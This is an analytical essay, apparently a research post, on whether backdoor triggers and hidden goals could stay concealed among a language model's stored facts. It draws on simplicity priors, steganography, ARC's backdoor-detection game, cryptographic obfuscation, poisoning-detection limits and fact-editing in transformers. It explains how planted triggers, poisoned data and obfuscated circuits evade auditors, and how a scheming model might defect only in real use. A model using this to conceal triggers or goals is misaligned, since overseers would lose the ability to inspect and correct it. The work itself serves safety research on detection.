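The simplicity argument compares two models that differ in one respect. Let M have description length L, and let M′ be the same model with one more behavior, which adds k bits. Suppose that training chooses between them as if each model had a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), which it then adjusted for how well the model predicts the data. If the extra behavior saves s bits of loss over the whole corpus, the odds of M′ against M are

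2^(−(L + k)) × 2^s / 2^(−L) = 2^(s − k).

This derivation is not from any of the papers discussed here. The length L cancels, so the size of the rest of the model makes no difference. A behavior that leaves the training loss unchanged has s = 0 and loses k bits of log-odds, so its odds are halved k times. For the 96-bit rule that answers one three-word phrase with another, the odds are about 1 in 8 × 10^28, whether the model contains a thousand bits of other material or two trillion. If training works like this, the objection's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, because the hidden item's odds don't depend on how small it is beside the stored facts.

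The same formula shows when storing a recurring fact shortens the total description. As an invented example, suppose a fact takes 40 bits to store and saves 8 bits each time it appears in the corpus, perhaps by raising the probability of the right word from 1 in 512 to 1 in 2. After n appearances the net saving is 8n − 40 bits, so storing the fact shortens the total only if it appears more than five times. Storing a trigger that never occurs in the data saves nothing.

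| Item, 40 bits to store | Appearances in the corpus | Net gain in bits | Odds of a model with the item against one without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 3 | −16 | 1 to 65,536 |
| Fact | 5 | 0 | even |
| Fact | 6 | 8 | 256 to 1 |
| Fact | 20 | 120 | about 10^36 to 1 |
| Trigger and its behavior | 0 | −40 | 1 to about a trillion |

Even if a memorized fact and a trigger are lookups of the same form, only the fact shortens the description of the corpus enough to offset the bits needed to store it. More training data increases the saving from the fact but not from the trigger.

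For the same reason, the calculation gives no protection against poisoned data. If an attacker plants examples of the three-word phrase and its reply, each can save up to 48 bits of loss, so two can offset the rule's 96 bits (own calculation). With more examples, the simplicity bias favors the backdoor.

### Evidence on when networks take on complexity

Marty and colleagues tested this kind of break-even point in trained networks. In their account, the cost of a model p on N examples is

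L(p) + N × d(p),

where d(p) is the average number of bits per example that the model wastes compared with the true probabilities. A complex model overtakes a simple one when N reaches the difference in their lengths divided by the difference in their waste. For a 40-bit fact that saves 8 bits each time, that is 40/8, or five appearances.

The handwritten-digit task was to decide whether a digit was 5 or higher. In one version, the digit's shape always indicated the correct answer, while its color was unreliable. Networks trained on few images relied on color, but networks trained on more images relied on shape.

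In another version, shape gave the wrong answer for about 15% of the images. Color indicated the answer in opposite ways in two groups of images, and only a watermark showed which group an image belonged to. Each group had 50 random watermarks, so a network had to learn 100 arbitrary patterns to use this cue. Networks relied on shape at first and switched to the watermarks when they had enough data. With more watermarks, the switch came later. Across all the configurations tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

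This is good evidence that small networks learn arbitrary content roughly when it shortens the encoding of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. It is weaker evidence for a general penalty on description length. Marty and colleagues estimated the length of each model with prequential coding, by training the same kind of network on one cue at a time. By this measure, a model is short if a network learns it from few examples, so the result partly means that networks rely first on the cues they learn fastest when trained on each alone.

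Every cue in these experiments also reduced the loss, so the experiments don't measure how strongly training works against a trigger that doesn't reduce it. The networks had two hidden layers and the images were 32 pixels square, a setup very different from a language model.

### The number of possible additions

A more basic problem is that the derivation compares M with only one particular M′. There are about 2^k different k-bit additions, each with a weight of 2^(−k) relative to M, so although the prior heavily penalizes each one, together they weigh about as much as M.

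That sum is slightly too high, because a description also has to show where an addition ends. In one code that Vitányi describes, encoding n bits of content takes about n + 2 log₂ n + 1 bits. All the additions with n bits of content then have a combined weight of about 1/(2n²) times that of M, and additions of every length together have about 0.8 times the weight of M (own calculation). So a prior of this kind gives little reason to expect a model with no idle content.

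Nearly all of that idle content would be harmless. If B of the k-bit additions would do damage, their combined odds are B × 2^(−k), so the class loses k − log₂ B bits. In the 96-bit rule, the phrase takes 48 bits and the reply 48. If any phrase can serve as the trigger, the phrase's bits no longer count, and the class of triggers for one reply loses only 48 bits. If about a million replies would also be harmful, the loss falls to 28 bits, or odds of roughly 1 in 270 million (own calculation). That is still a large penalty, but it shrinks as more behaviors count as harmful.

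Counting arguments are prominent in the debate about scheming, in which a model performs well in training to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considers the argument that schemers would outnumber other kinds of well-performing model, because many different long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, while the other kinds need fairly specific goals. He gives a loose version of this argument some weight, but warns against confusing the simplicity of the whole set of goals that lead to scheming with the simplicity of any one goal in it.

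Carlsmith also doubts that the numbers translate directly into probabilities, because training may favor one kind of model over another. In an example with invented figures, there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel that advantage. This reply is less useful against an idle trigger, because training can select only between models that behave differently on the training data, and a model with a trigger behaves the same as one without it until the trigger occurs.

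### How closely training resembles the prior

The derivation also assumes that training acts like a prior proportional to 2^(−L). Mingard and colleagues found something close to this in small networks computing Boolean functions. Carlsmith is unsure how much the theory behind such results adds. The bound seems to him to hold for any distribution over weights, in which case we would learn little from it about neural networks in particular. He considers the experiments more substantial.

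The evidence on stored facts fits the assumption only loosely. In the calculation above, a fact is worth storing after six appearances, but the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on invented biographies stored only about half as much after 100 exposures to each fact as after 1,000. Feldman's theorem, by contrast, implies that an accurate learner must memorize some examples it has seen only once, while under the prior, storing an example that appears once saves at most as many bits as it adds.

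Gradient descent lowers the loss without regard to description length. A trigger that never fires during training has no effect on the loss, so the data create no pressure to build it, or to remove it if it arises otherwise, for example as a side effect of something useful. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step and so tends to gradually remove structures that do nothing. But weight decay depends on the size of the weights, not on how many bits it takes to describe them.

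The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing for expecting a preference for simplicity is that a simpler algorithm uses fewer parameters, which leaves more for other uses. On this view, an addition displaces whatever else the model could have stored in the same space. A 96-bit trigger displaces about two 40-bit facts. If each fact would have appeared 20 times in 15 trillion tokens and saved 8 bits each time, the model loses 320 bits of savings, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ bits per token (own calculation), which is far too little to notice. A model with spare capacity can store the trigger without losing any facts.

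So the same 96 bits make a trigger almost impossible under the prior but take up almost none of the model's capacity. The objection from stored facts is much stronger when we consider capacity, because then the size of an item relative to the model's capacity matters.

Carlsmith's estimates for goals raise the same issue. He assumes that at most 1% of a model with a trillion parameters represents concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 of them. Each then takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A model trained to be honest needs the concept of honesty whatever its goals are, so a goal may add only a pointer to a concept the model already has. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, a pointer needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith concludes that differences in simplicity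 between goals are plausibly very small, though he warns against relying on such a crude picture.

He makes these estimates to question the claim that simplicity favors schemers, but they equally weaken the claim that simplicity rules schemers out. As a share of a trillion parameters, 50 is negligible. Under a prior proportional to 2^(−L), though, a 50-bit difference would mean odds of about 10^15 to 1 in favor of the goal with the shorter description.

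The goal a model pursues need not be the one its designers intended. The derivation compares a model with the same model plus something extra. That fits an idle trigger, but a schemer would have a different goal in place of the intended one. Many goals would lead to scheming, so some of them may be easier to specify than the intended goal, and replacing it would then save bits. However, a schemer also has to work out when to cooperate and when to defect, which Carlsmith thinks could take extra parameters. For a hidden goal, k could therefore be positive or negative.

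## What hiding among stored facts would require

A trigger or a goal might get into a model because it takes few bits, but whether it stays unnoticed depends on who examines the model and what methods they can use. An item is hidden from an examiner if no method the examiner can carry out distinguishes models with the item from models without it noticeably better than chance.

The definition doesn't specify what information the examiner has (the model's answers, its weights, its training data), how much computing time is available, or what question the examiner is trying to answer. The question might be whether a model contains any trigger, whether a particular input is one, or what a particular entry does. A trigger can be impossible to find from scratch but obvious to someone who already has the right input.

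### Perfect concealment

Steganography is the practice of concealing that a message exists, whereas cryptography conceals only its content. In the standard story, two prisoners exchange letters that a warden reads, so a letter with a secret message in it has to pass for an ordinary one. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, give the definition of success that Christian Cachin proposed. Let P be the probability distribution of ordinary letters and Q that of letters with a message inside. Concealment is perfect if P and Q are identical. Otherwise the measure of how far it falls short is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

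D(P‖Q) = the sum over all letters x of P(x) × log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

which is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The warden can make two kinds of error, flagging an innocent letter or passing one that hides a message. According to *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), the probabilities of these errors under the best possible test add up to 1 − V, where V is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of letters. A divergence of 0.001 bits keeps V below 0.02, so the error probabilities add up to at least 0.98, compared with 1 for a coin flip (own calculation). A weaker standard, which *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) presents alongside Cachin's, requires only that no test with a feasible running time does noticeably better than chance. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser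 and colleagues meet this weaker standard.

For a language model, P would be the distribution of weight files that honest training might produce across random seeds and samples of data, and Q the distribution of weight files with a hidden item. An item is perfectly hidden among stored facts only if P and Q are identical, so that every property of a model is equally common in both. Honest training would then have to produce items of the same kind at the same rate, which means honest models would already contain plenty of entries just like the hidden one. A tamperer would gain only the knowledge of where one of them is.

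A cover can also conceal only a limited amount of information. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that a perfectly secure system can hide at most as many bits per message as the entropy of the source, and *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives methods that approach this limit for sources with limited memory. A form letter with fixed wording therefore can't hide anything, but every digit in a random string could carry part of a secret. This seems to strongly support the objection, because 14 billion bits of incompressible facts would appear to have room for 14 billion hidden bits.

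But facts have correct values, which leaves almost no freedom to hide a message in them from an examiner who can check them against the training corpus. Changing a birth date to carry a message would also make the model wrong about the date, and training reduces such errors. A message could still be hidden in the model's mistakes and in which facts it happened to learn. If a model has learned about half of 100 million obscure facts, in no predictable pattern, the selection could carry up to 100 million bits (own calculation).

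Hiding a behavior among stored facts requires knowing what an ordinary cover looks like, which here means honestly trained weights. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) points out that nobody knows the exact distribution of real digital images, so practical schemes for hiding messages in them are all imperfect. Nobody knows the distribution of honestly trained weights either. Under the square root law for imperfect schemes, the amount one can hide at a fixed risk of discovery grows only with the square root of the cover's size. The square root of 14 billion is about 118,000. The law leaves out a constant that would have to be measured, but a rule of 96 bits is small even by this standard.

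### Four kinds of item

The simplest behavior to hide is one more entry with the same form as a fact, such as the 96-bit rule that answers one three-word phrase with another. It needs only an ordinary lookup. The entry goes unnoticed only until someone types the phrase and sees the reply, reads the entry in a list of the model's entries, or finds that the corpus doesn't account for it.

The same entry is much harder to find by asking questions if no tester would think of the phrase. With a vocabulary of 65,536 words, there are about 281 trillion three-word phrases, and a tester who tried a million a second would need almost nine years to try them all. A five-word phrase adds only 32 bits to the entry, for a total of 128, but extends the search to about 38 billion years (own calculation).

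Hiding a behavior among stored facts protects it much less against someone who can search the weights. A plain lookup has to respond to its key, so the network must contain some trace of that key. Kaneko applied an existing search method to models whose trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. When the set had one or two strings, the search produced examples from which a defender could learn the condition as easily as from correctly labeled ones. With ten strings, most runs did not produce examples that good. The search was also given the reply to look for, which an auditor usually won't know.

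A model could keep the phrase itself out of its weights by storing only a scrambled version, as websites do with passwords, and scrambling each incoming phrase to compare with it. If the scrambling is a one-way function, a listing of the model's stored facts would show only the scrambled value. But the model would also have to contain the scrambling procedure, which serves no purpose in predicting text, and an auditor might notice the procedure even without being able to reverse it. Transformers can carry out such operations, as shown by work Kaneko cites from Draguns and colleagues, which compiled cryptographic functions directly into transformer weights.

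A computation can also be spread over many entries that look harmless individually. Suppose one entry holds 96 random bits, and a second holds the same bits, flipped wherever the secret rule has a 1. Each string alone is random, and the rule can be recovered only by comparing the two. The model also has to store the locations of the pieces. If 14 billion bits of facts are divided into entries of 40 bits, there are 350 million entries, and identifying one takes about 28 bits. A computation spread over 1,000 entries then needs about 28,000 bits to locate them, which is two millionths of the model's capacity (own calculation).

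The weak point of this arrangement is the mechanism that gathers and combines the pieces, since it is not a lookup and it links facts that have no reason to be used together. But it can still look ordinary. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu) describes an example found by Thomas Read. A simple formula made of ANDs and ORs outputs yes when its last two inputs are both yes. A longer version gives a different output for exactly one combination of inputs, in which all but the last are yes. Yet on random inputs, every gate in the longer version receives every combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a search for rarely used parts finds nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals the difference. With 50 inputs, one part of the rewritten formula switches on only about once in 560 trillion random inputs (own calculation).

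A goal could take fewer bits than any of these, about 50 by Carlsmith's rough figures, if it only points to a concept that the model already stores. To act on the goal, the model also needs procedures for working out which outputs would serve it and, if the model is a schemer, when to hold back. A capable model may have many of these procedures for other reasons, so the added length could stay small. A list of the model's entries would include the concept but wouldn't show whether the model pursues it. An auditor would learn more by tracing what the model's planning uses, or by comparing its behavior across many situations, because an active goal affects far more than the reply to one phrase.

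| Item | Bits to store | Computation beyond lookup | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry like any fact | 96 | None | Typing the phrase, listing the entries, or checking them against the corpus |
| Entry with a key no tester would guess | 128 with a five-word phrase | None, or a one-way function if the weights must not contain the phrase | Listing the entries or searching the weights; otherwise, noticing the one-way function |
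| Computation spread over 1,000 entries | About 28,000 for pointers, plus the computation | Gathering and combining the pieces | Tracing how the pieces come together |
| Goal that points to a stored concept | About 50 for the pointer, plus its connections | Planning, and judging when to act | Tracing what the planning draws on, or comparing behavior across situations |

### Rare, unreadable or obfuscated

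People call an item hidden for three different reasons. It may be rare, so that ordinary inputs almost never activate it. It may be unreadable, meaning the examiner's tools can't turn the weights into a description of what it does. Or it may be cryptographically obfuscated, in which case no feasible tool could do so.

None of rarity, unreadability and obfuscation implies the other two. A telephone number that nobody calls is still readable in the directory. A procedure that handles grammar runs on every sentence, yet researchers may have no idea how it works. Better tools can make an unreadable item readable, but an obfuscated item would stay unreadable however good the tools became.

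A model with room for a billion facts has room for an entry that nobody ever asks about. How readable that entry is depends on how the network encodes entries in general, not on how many it stores. Obfuscating the entry would require a separate mechanism, which spare storage alone does not create.

### A game of detection

The formal result that bears most directly on rare behaviors comes from the same paper by Christiano and colleagues, who study backdoors as a game. It uses a class F of functions that answer every input with 0 or 1. F could contain, for example, every function that a certain network can compute under some setting of its weights. The game runs as follows:

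1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks an input x* from D. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a second function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on inputs drawn from D the two may disagree with a probability of at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f together with a fresh random input from D, or f* together with x*. The defender gets the complete description of the function, can draw more inputs from D, and must say which of the two cases it is.

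The defender therefore has the suspicious input from the start. This is true of a monitor that checks each input as it arrives, but an auditor with no particular input to test has a harder task. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post from the Alignment Research Center, calls the monitor's task dynamic detection and the auditor's task static detection.

The attacker has to accept a random trigger because the defender would otherwise have no chance. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take any two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender could not tell from the functions which one it was.

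### When detection is possible

The outcome depends on how freely the functions in F can vary, which the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every pattern of 0s and 1s on those inputs, some function in the class produces it. The VC dimension, VC(F), is the size of the largest set that F shatters.

The class of rules of the form "answer 1 to every number above t" has a VC dimension of 1. Any single number can get a 0 or a 1, depending on t, but no t gives the smaller of two numbers a 1 and the larger a 0. The class of all tables with a million yes-or-no entries has a VC dimension of a million, since every entry can vary independently. ARC puts the VC dimension of neural networks near their number of parameters.

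Under the theorem, a defender with unlimited computing time can detect the backdoor with confidence approaching 1 exactly when ε = o(1/VC(F)), meaning that ε times VC(F) shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. The proof also gives explicit bounds. If d stands for VC(F), the defender's best achievable chance of winning is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that it never falls below one half. When d is a million and ε is one in a billion, that best chance is between 98.5% and 99.95%. When ε is one in a million, the attacker can keep it at one half or negligibly above (own calculation).

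The defender relearns the function from examples of its behavior. It draws about 1/(5ε) examples, uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, repeats this many times with new examples, and takes the majority prediction. If the majority prediction differs from the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor.

This can go wrong in two ways. First, a set of examples might include an input on which f and f* disagree, but at this sample size the probability is at most one fifth, and voting makes the effect negligible. Second, the learner might predict badly. A classical theorem shows that some learner has an error rate of at most d/m with m − 1 examples, which here is less than 5dε and leads to the bound of 15dε.

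The attacker takes a set of d inputs that F shatters, gives each a random answer, and flips the answer at the trigger. The original and altered functions are then both random patterns, so the defender has no basis for telling them apart.

Surprisingly, a rarer trigger is therefore easier to catch in this game. If the trigger for a model with 7 billion parameters is a phrase of three particular words, and all words are equally likely, then ε is about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, dε is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the defender could win at least 99.96% of the time (own calculation). This is only an illustration, since words are not equally likely, language models do more than answer 0 or 1, and the relearning method in the proof takes exponential time.

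Stored facts cause a further difficulty that the paper doesn't discuss but that follows from its method. The guarantee is an average over ordinary inputs. The relearned functions lack the trigger because their examples almost certainly missed it, and for the same reason they lack any equally rare fact that no rule would predict. If someone asks the model about such a fact, the majority of the relearned functions will disagree with its correct answer, and the defender will report a backdoor. Relearning therefore identifies answers that the rest of the model's behavior doesn't support, which include obscure facts as well as responses to triggers.

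### One altered entry in a million

The attacker's half of the proof is easiest to see in a table. Suppose a table has a million keys and a fair coin decided whether each entry is 0 or 1, so all 2^1,000,000 possible tables are equally likely. If someone then picks a key at random and flips its entry, the result is still equally likely to be any of those tables.

An examiner who has only the table can't do better than chance at telling whether anyone changed it, even with unlimited time and even knowing which entry is under suspicion. Hiding the change this way uses no cryptography. In the theorem's terms, d is a million and ε is one in a million, so their product is 1. In Cachin's terms, the divergence is zero, which means the concealment is perfect.

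Anyone with a record of the correct values can find the single altered entry by comparison. For 1,000,000 entries, 20 bits recorded before the change are enough (own calculation). If the keys are numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, each number can be written with 20 binary digits. The record covers the numbers of all keys whose entry is 1, and for each digit position it stores whether the count of 1s is odd or even. After a single flip, the positions where the new results differ from the recorded ones are the positions of the 1s in the altered key's number. Nobody has such a record for a language model, because there was never a clean copy to make it from. An examiner can instead check individual facts against the corpus, if the facts can be extracted from the weights.

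A listing of the table also helps by showing the examiner the content of every entry, including the altered one, though not that anyone altered it. This is useless if the entries are bare 0s and 1s. If they were replies in English and one told the reader to send a password to a stranger, the examiner would object to it without knowing it had been altered. Christiano and colleagues describe a formal counterpart, a class of functions that each follow a random pattern except at one special-cased input, which appears openly in the function's description. They prove that no efficient algorithm can learn this class, but the defender only has to check whether the given input is the special case.

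The altered table therefore supports the objection for entries that look innocent, such as a wrong date, and much less for entries that are obviously alarming. But many harmful replies would look innocent in a list, such as "Approved" from a model that controls a bank's payments.

What an examiner can conclude also depends on what counts as a record. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who replaces part of the training data, and compares detectors with increasing amounts of information. The weakest detector has the trained model and some clean examples. The next has the training data itself, a stronger one also has the exact distribution of clean data, and the strongest has the distribution of the attacker's examples as well.

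Pichler and colleagues prove that if the number of possible examples is unlimited, any detector without that last piece of information does no better than chance against some combination of clean data and attack. With a finite number of possible examples, they find that a detector that works against every attack is feasible only for the smallest tabular data sets. Knowing what clean data look like is evidently not enough, because clean data could have contained each of the examples the attacker uses. The impossibility result no longer applies if no poisoned example could occur in clean data, and someone who examines the table with a record of correct values is in this position. They stress that detectors built for particular attacks can still succeed.

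### Detection with limited computing time

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a defender can win with high confidence in polynomial time (a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), as long as ε is small enough. A class is efficiently defendable if an efficient algorithm can learn its functions from examples, because the defender can use that algorithm instead of the slow learner in the majority vote.

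Defense can also be faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2^(−k) of them, so a tree with few leaves sends few ordinary inputs to deep leaves. But if the original and altered trees agree almost everywhere, at least one of them must use a deep leaf for the trigger. The defender therefore runs the tree once and checks the depth of the leaf it reaches. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and an error rate of 1%, the alarm level is a depth of 17, and the proof covers any ε below 10⁻¹⁰ (own calculation).

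The method determines rarity directly from the mechanism, without relearning anything, but it does not help with a table of facts. If a table of about a million entries is written as a tree, every leaf is at depth 20, so an altered entry is exactly as deep as the others. The proof would also require an ε of about 10⁻¹⁶, while one altered entry gives 10⁻⁶ (own calculation).

The negative result concerns Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that can express essentially whatever a neural network can. Circuits of polynomial size are not efficiently defendable if two cryptographic tools, one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that if two programs behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell their rewritten versions apart.

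The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, and obfuscates it. After a trigger is chosen at random, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which computes the function correctly on every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about its value there. The altered program, which is also obfuscated, uses the punctured key and has the wrong answer for the trigger written into it.

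An intermediate program, with the punctured key and the right answer written in, shows why the defender fails. It behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Replacing the right answer with the wrong one is also undetectable, because the right answer looks random to someone who has only the punctured key. The defender therefore does no better than chance, even when given the trigger.

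The defender fails against both the circuit and the table, but for different reasons. In the circuit, ε is 2^(−n) for inputs of n bits, far below the theorem's threshold, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. The evidence is there, but nobody can feasibly extract it. The table contains no evidence, so no amount of computing would help. A defender could detect the altered circuit with the attacker's original secret key, and the altered table with a record of the entries.

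### Whether training would conceal anything

An attacker chose all of these constructions to defeat a defender. Gradient descent only lowers the loss and is not designed to conceal anything. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) raises this objection as "SGD is not a cryptographer" (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method). It responds with the hypothesis that ordinary safety training could have the same effect as an attacker.

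The complaint seems right for cryptographic obfuscation in the strict sense. Christiano and colleagues think their own circuit construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training. Kaneko's experiments also support the complaint. Some models in those experiments failed to learn a cryptographically hard condition, but after training on 10,000 triggers, they could tell the triggers they had seen from the other inputs they had seen with 82% to 87% accuracy. They had memorized cases, as something like a long list of extra entries, without learning a cryptographic check.

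Christiano and colleagues find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense. ARC observes that most trained networks remain largely opaque to researchers who try to understand them. Nobody designed these networks to be opaque, so a network can be hard to read without any intent to hide something.

A harmful reply can also escape testing because its trigger is rare, whether or not anything has worked to conceal it. In his talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) says that current alignment techniques are good at improving average performance on the inputs used in training but give no good guarantees for the worst case. If a particular three-word phrase triggered the harmful reply, a billion random test prompts would have about one chance in 280,000 of including that phrase (own calculation).

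This answers the complaint for anyone who relies on testing. But rarity doesn't protect an entry from someone who inspects the weights, so its value for hiding depends on how legible stored entries turn out to be. Rarity also doesn't explain why the entry would exist. Without poisoned data, a trigger that never fires during training has no benefit there, as the comparison of added lengths showed. The strongest case for hidden entries therefore still involves a person who plants them.

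A hidden goal is different because the model itself might conceal it. ARC treats scheming, which it calls deceptive alignment, as a special kind of backdoor inserted by the training process instead of an attacker. The permitted disagreement ε should then be small, since training would remove misbehavior that occurred often. Taken at face value, the theorem would make detection possible in principle.

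ARC doesn't accept it without reservations. The defender's method works by drawing new examples that miss a random trigger, but a scheming model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about its situation. A copy trained from scratch could develop the same goal for the same reasons, and would then vote the same way as the original. A trigger that is rare in training could also be present in nearly every conversation after release if it amounts to "this is real use".

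The defender has one advantage that the game leaves out. A developer who suspects a model of scheming has the training data, the code and the full history of the training run. ARC compares this to having the attacker's secret key in the circuit construction, which would make detection easy. But there is a known way to use the secret key, while nobody yet knows how to turn the records of a training run into a test for a hidden goal.

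## How facts and general procedures differ in the weights

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward layer processes each token's list separately. The feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*), so most research on stored facts has started there.

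### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Leaving out constant terms, the output of a feed-forward layer is

FF(x) = the sum over i of σ(k_i · x) v_i,

where x is the incoming list of numbers and each i is one neuron. The neuron's key k_i is a list of the same length as x. To compute k_i · x, the network multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, so the total is large when x resembles the key. The activation function σ, for example ReLU, turns negative totals into zero. The neuron then adds its value v_i to the output, in proportion to how well its key matched.

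Suppose a layer has to store the locations of three landmarks. If it has three neurons, each can have one landmark as its key and that landmark's city as its value. The Colosseum then activates only its neuron, and the layer outputs "Rome". Anyone inspecting the layer could read each fact from a single neuron.

Two neurons can store three facts about which city a landmark is in. Suppose the Eiffel Tower activates neuron 1, the Colosseum activates neuron 2, and the Space Needle activates both. Neuron 1 adds 3 points to Paris and 2 to Seattle, and neuron 2 adds 3 points to Rome and 2 to Seattle. Each landmark then gives the correct city the highest score, including the Space Needle, which gives Seattle 4 points and Paris and Rome 3 each.

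| Landmark | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Paris | Rome | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Colosseum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Space Needle | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The right city always gets the most points, even though no neuron stands for the Space Needle. If neuron 1 were removed, the model would lose the Eiffel Tower's location and place the Space Needle in Rome.

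Real networks can store far more facts by sharing neurons like this. If x has 4,096 numbers, each neuron has 8,192 weights, half in its key and half in its value. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, those weights could hold about 400 facts of 40 bits each (own calculation). A network that used a whole neuron for each fact would waste nearly all of that capacity.

Geva and colleagues looked at what the neurons of a trained model respond to. Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They sampled 160 neurons and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 text openings that activated each one most strongly. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron responded to text about television shows, and another to text that ended in a time range.

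These patterns are much broader than single facts. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron in it. So the output usually comes from a combination of neurons, as it does for the Space Needle.

Researchers still use this description. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula and describes the layer as a possible "knowledge retrieval module". (Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's activity into readable parts.)

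### From a name to an answer

The formula describes one layer, but a model uses many to recall a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) three times on each prompt to find which layers matter. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the first run was normal and the model answered "Seattle". In the second run, they added noise to the tokens of the name, which usually made the model stop giving that answer. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run. If the answer came back, that state carried information about the fact.

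Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the effect at that position. Restoring their contribution alone brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the order of events, using GPT-2 XL and a 6-billion-parameter model called GPT-J. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", recall goes roughly like this:

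1. Recognition. The model brings the parts of the name together at its last token. "Beats" and "Music" mean little separately.
2. Enrichment. Early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject at that position, before the model has used the question. After "Iron Man", the representation in GPT-2 pointed to words such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". At its best, nearly half of the 50 words that such a representation pointed to most strongly came from Wikipedia passages about the subject.
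3. Extraction. The relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, then pick out the attribute that fits it, here "Apple".

The evidence for this order comes from blocking attention in a few layers at a time. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered that probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

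Geva and colleagues found that attention heads extracted the attribute in about 70% of predictions. These heads often stored subject-attribute pairs in their own weights, so a complete inventory of a model's facts could not come from the feed-forward layers alone. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that several independent mechanisms contribute to an answer such as the country of the Colosseum, and that the model reaches the right answer because their contributions add up.

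Meng and colleagues also wrote new facts into the weights. They treated the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a table in which multiplying W by a key gives the stored value. To make a new key k* return a new value v*, they replaced W with

W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

Here Λ is proportional to the difference between v* and the layer's output before the edit. C is a statistic of the keys that occur in ordinary text, and it directs the change away from those keys so that other entries are altered as little as possible. One such edit can make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after the edit.

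This shows that someone with access to the weights can add a lookup by changing a single matrix. It is weaker evidence about where the original fact was stored, because the new entry may override an old one that remains elsewhere. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes later work in which researchers changed facts by editing weights outside the locations where tracing had found those facts.

### What there is to read in a lookup

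Tracing identifies the layers involved but doesn't show how they turn a name into an attribute. *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated this by studying how Pythia 2.8B, an open-weights model, recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. The team isolated five feed-forward layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that reliably produced the sport from the two tokens of a name, but could not explain how those neurons did it.

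The team came to think there may be nothing more to explain. In a pure memorization task, earlier examples don't help with a new one, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't tell anyone which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. In a generalization task, by contrast, many inputs share features that help with the answer. For example, an image classifier can detect vertical edges, and a researcher who finds the edge detector has understood a step of the procedure.

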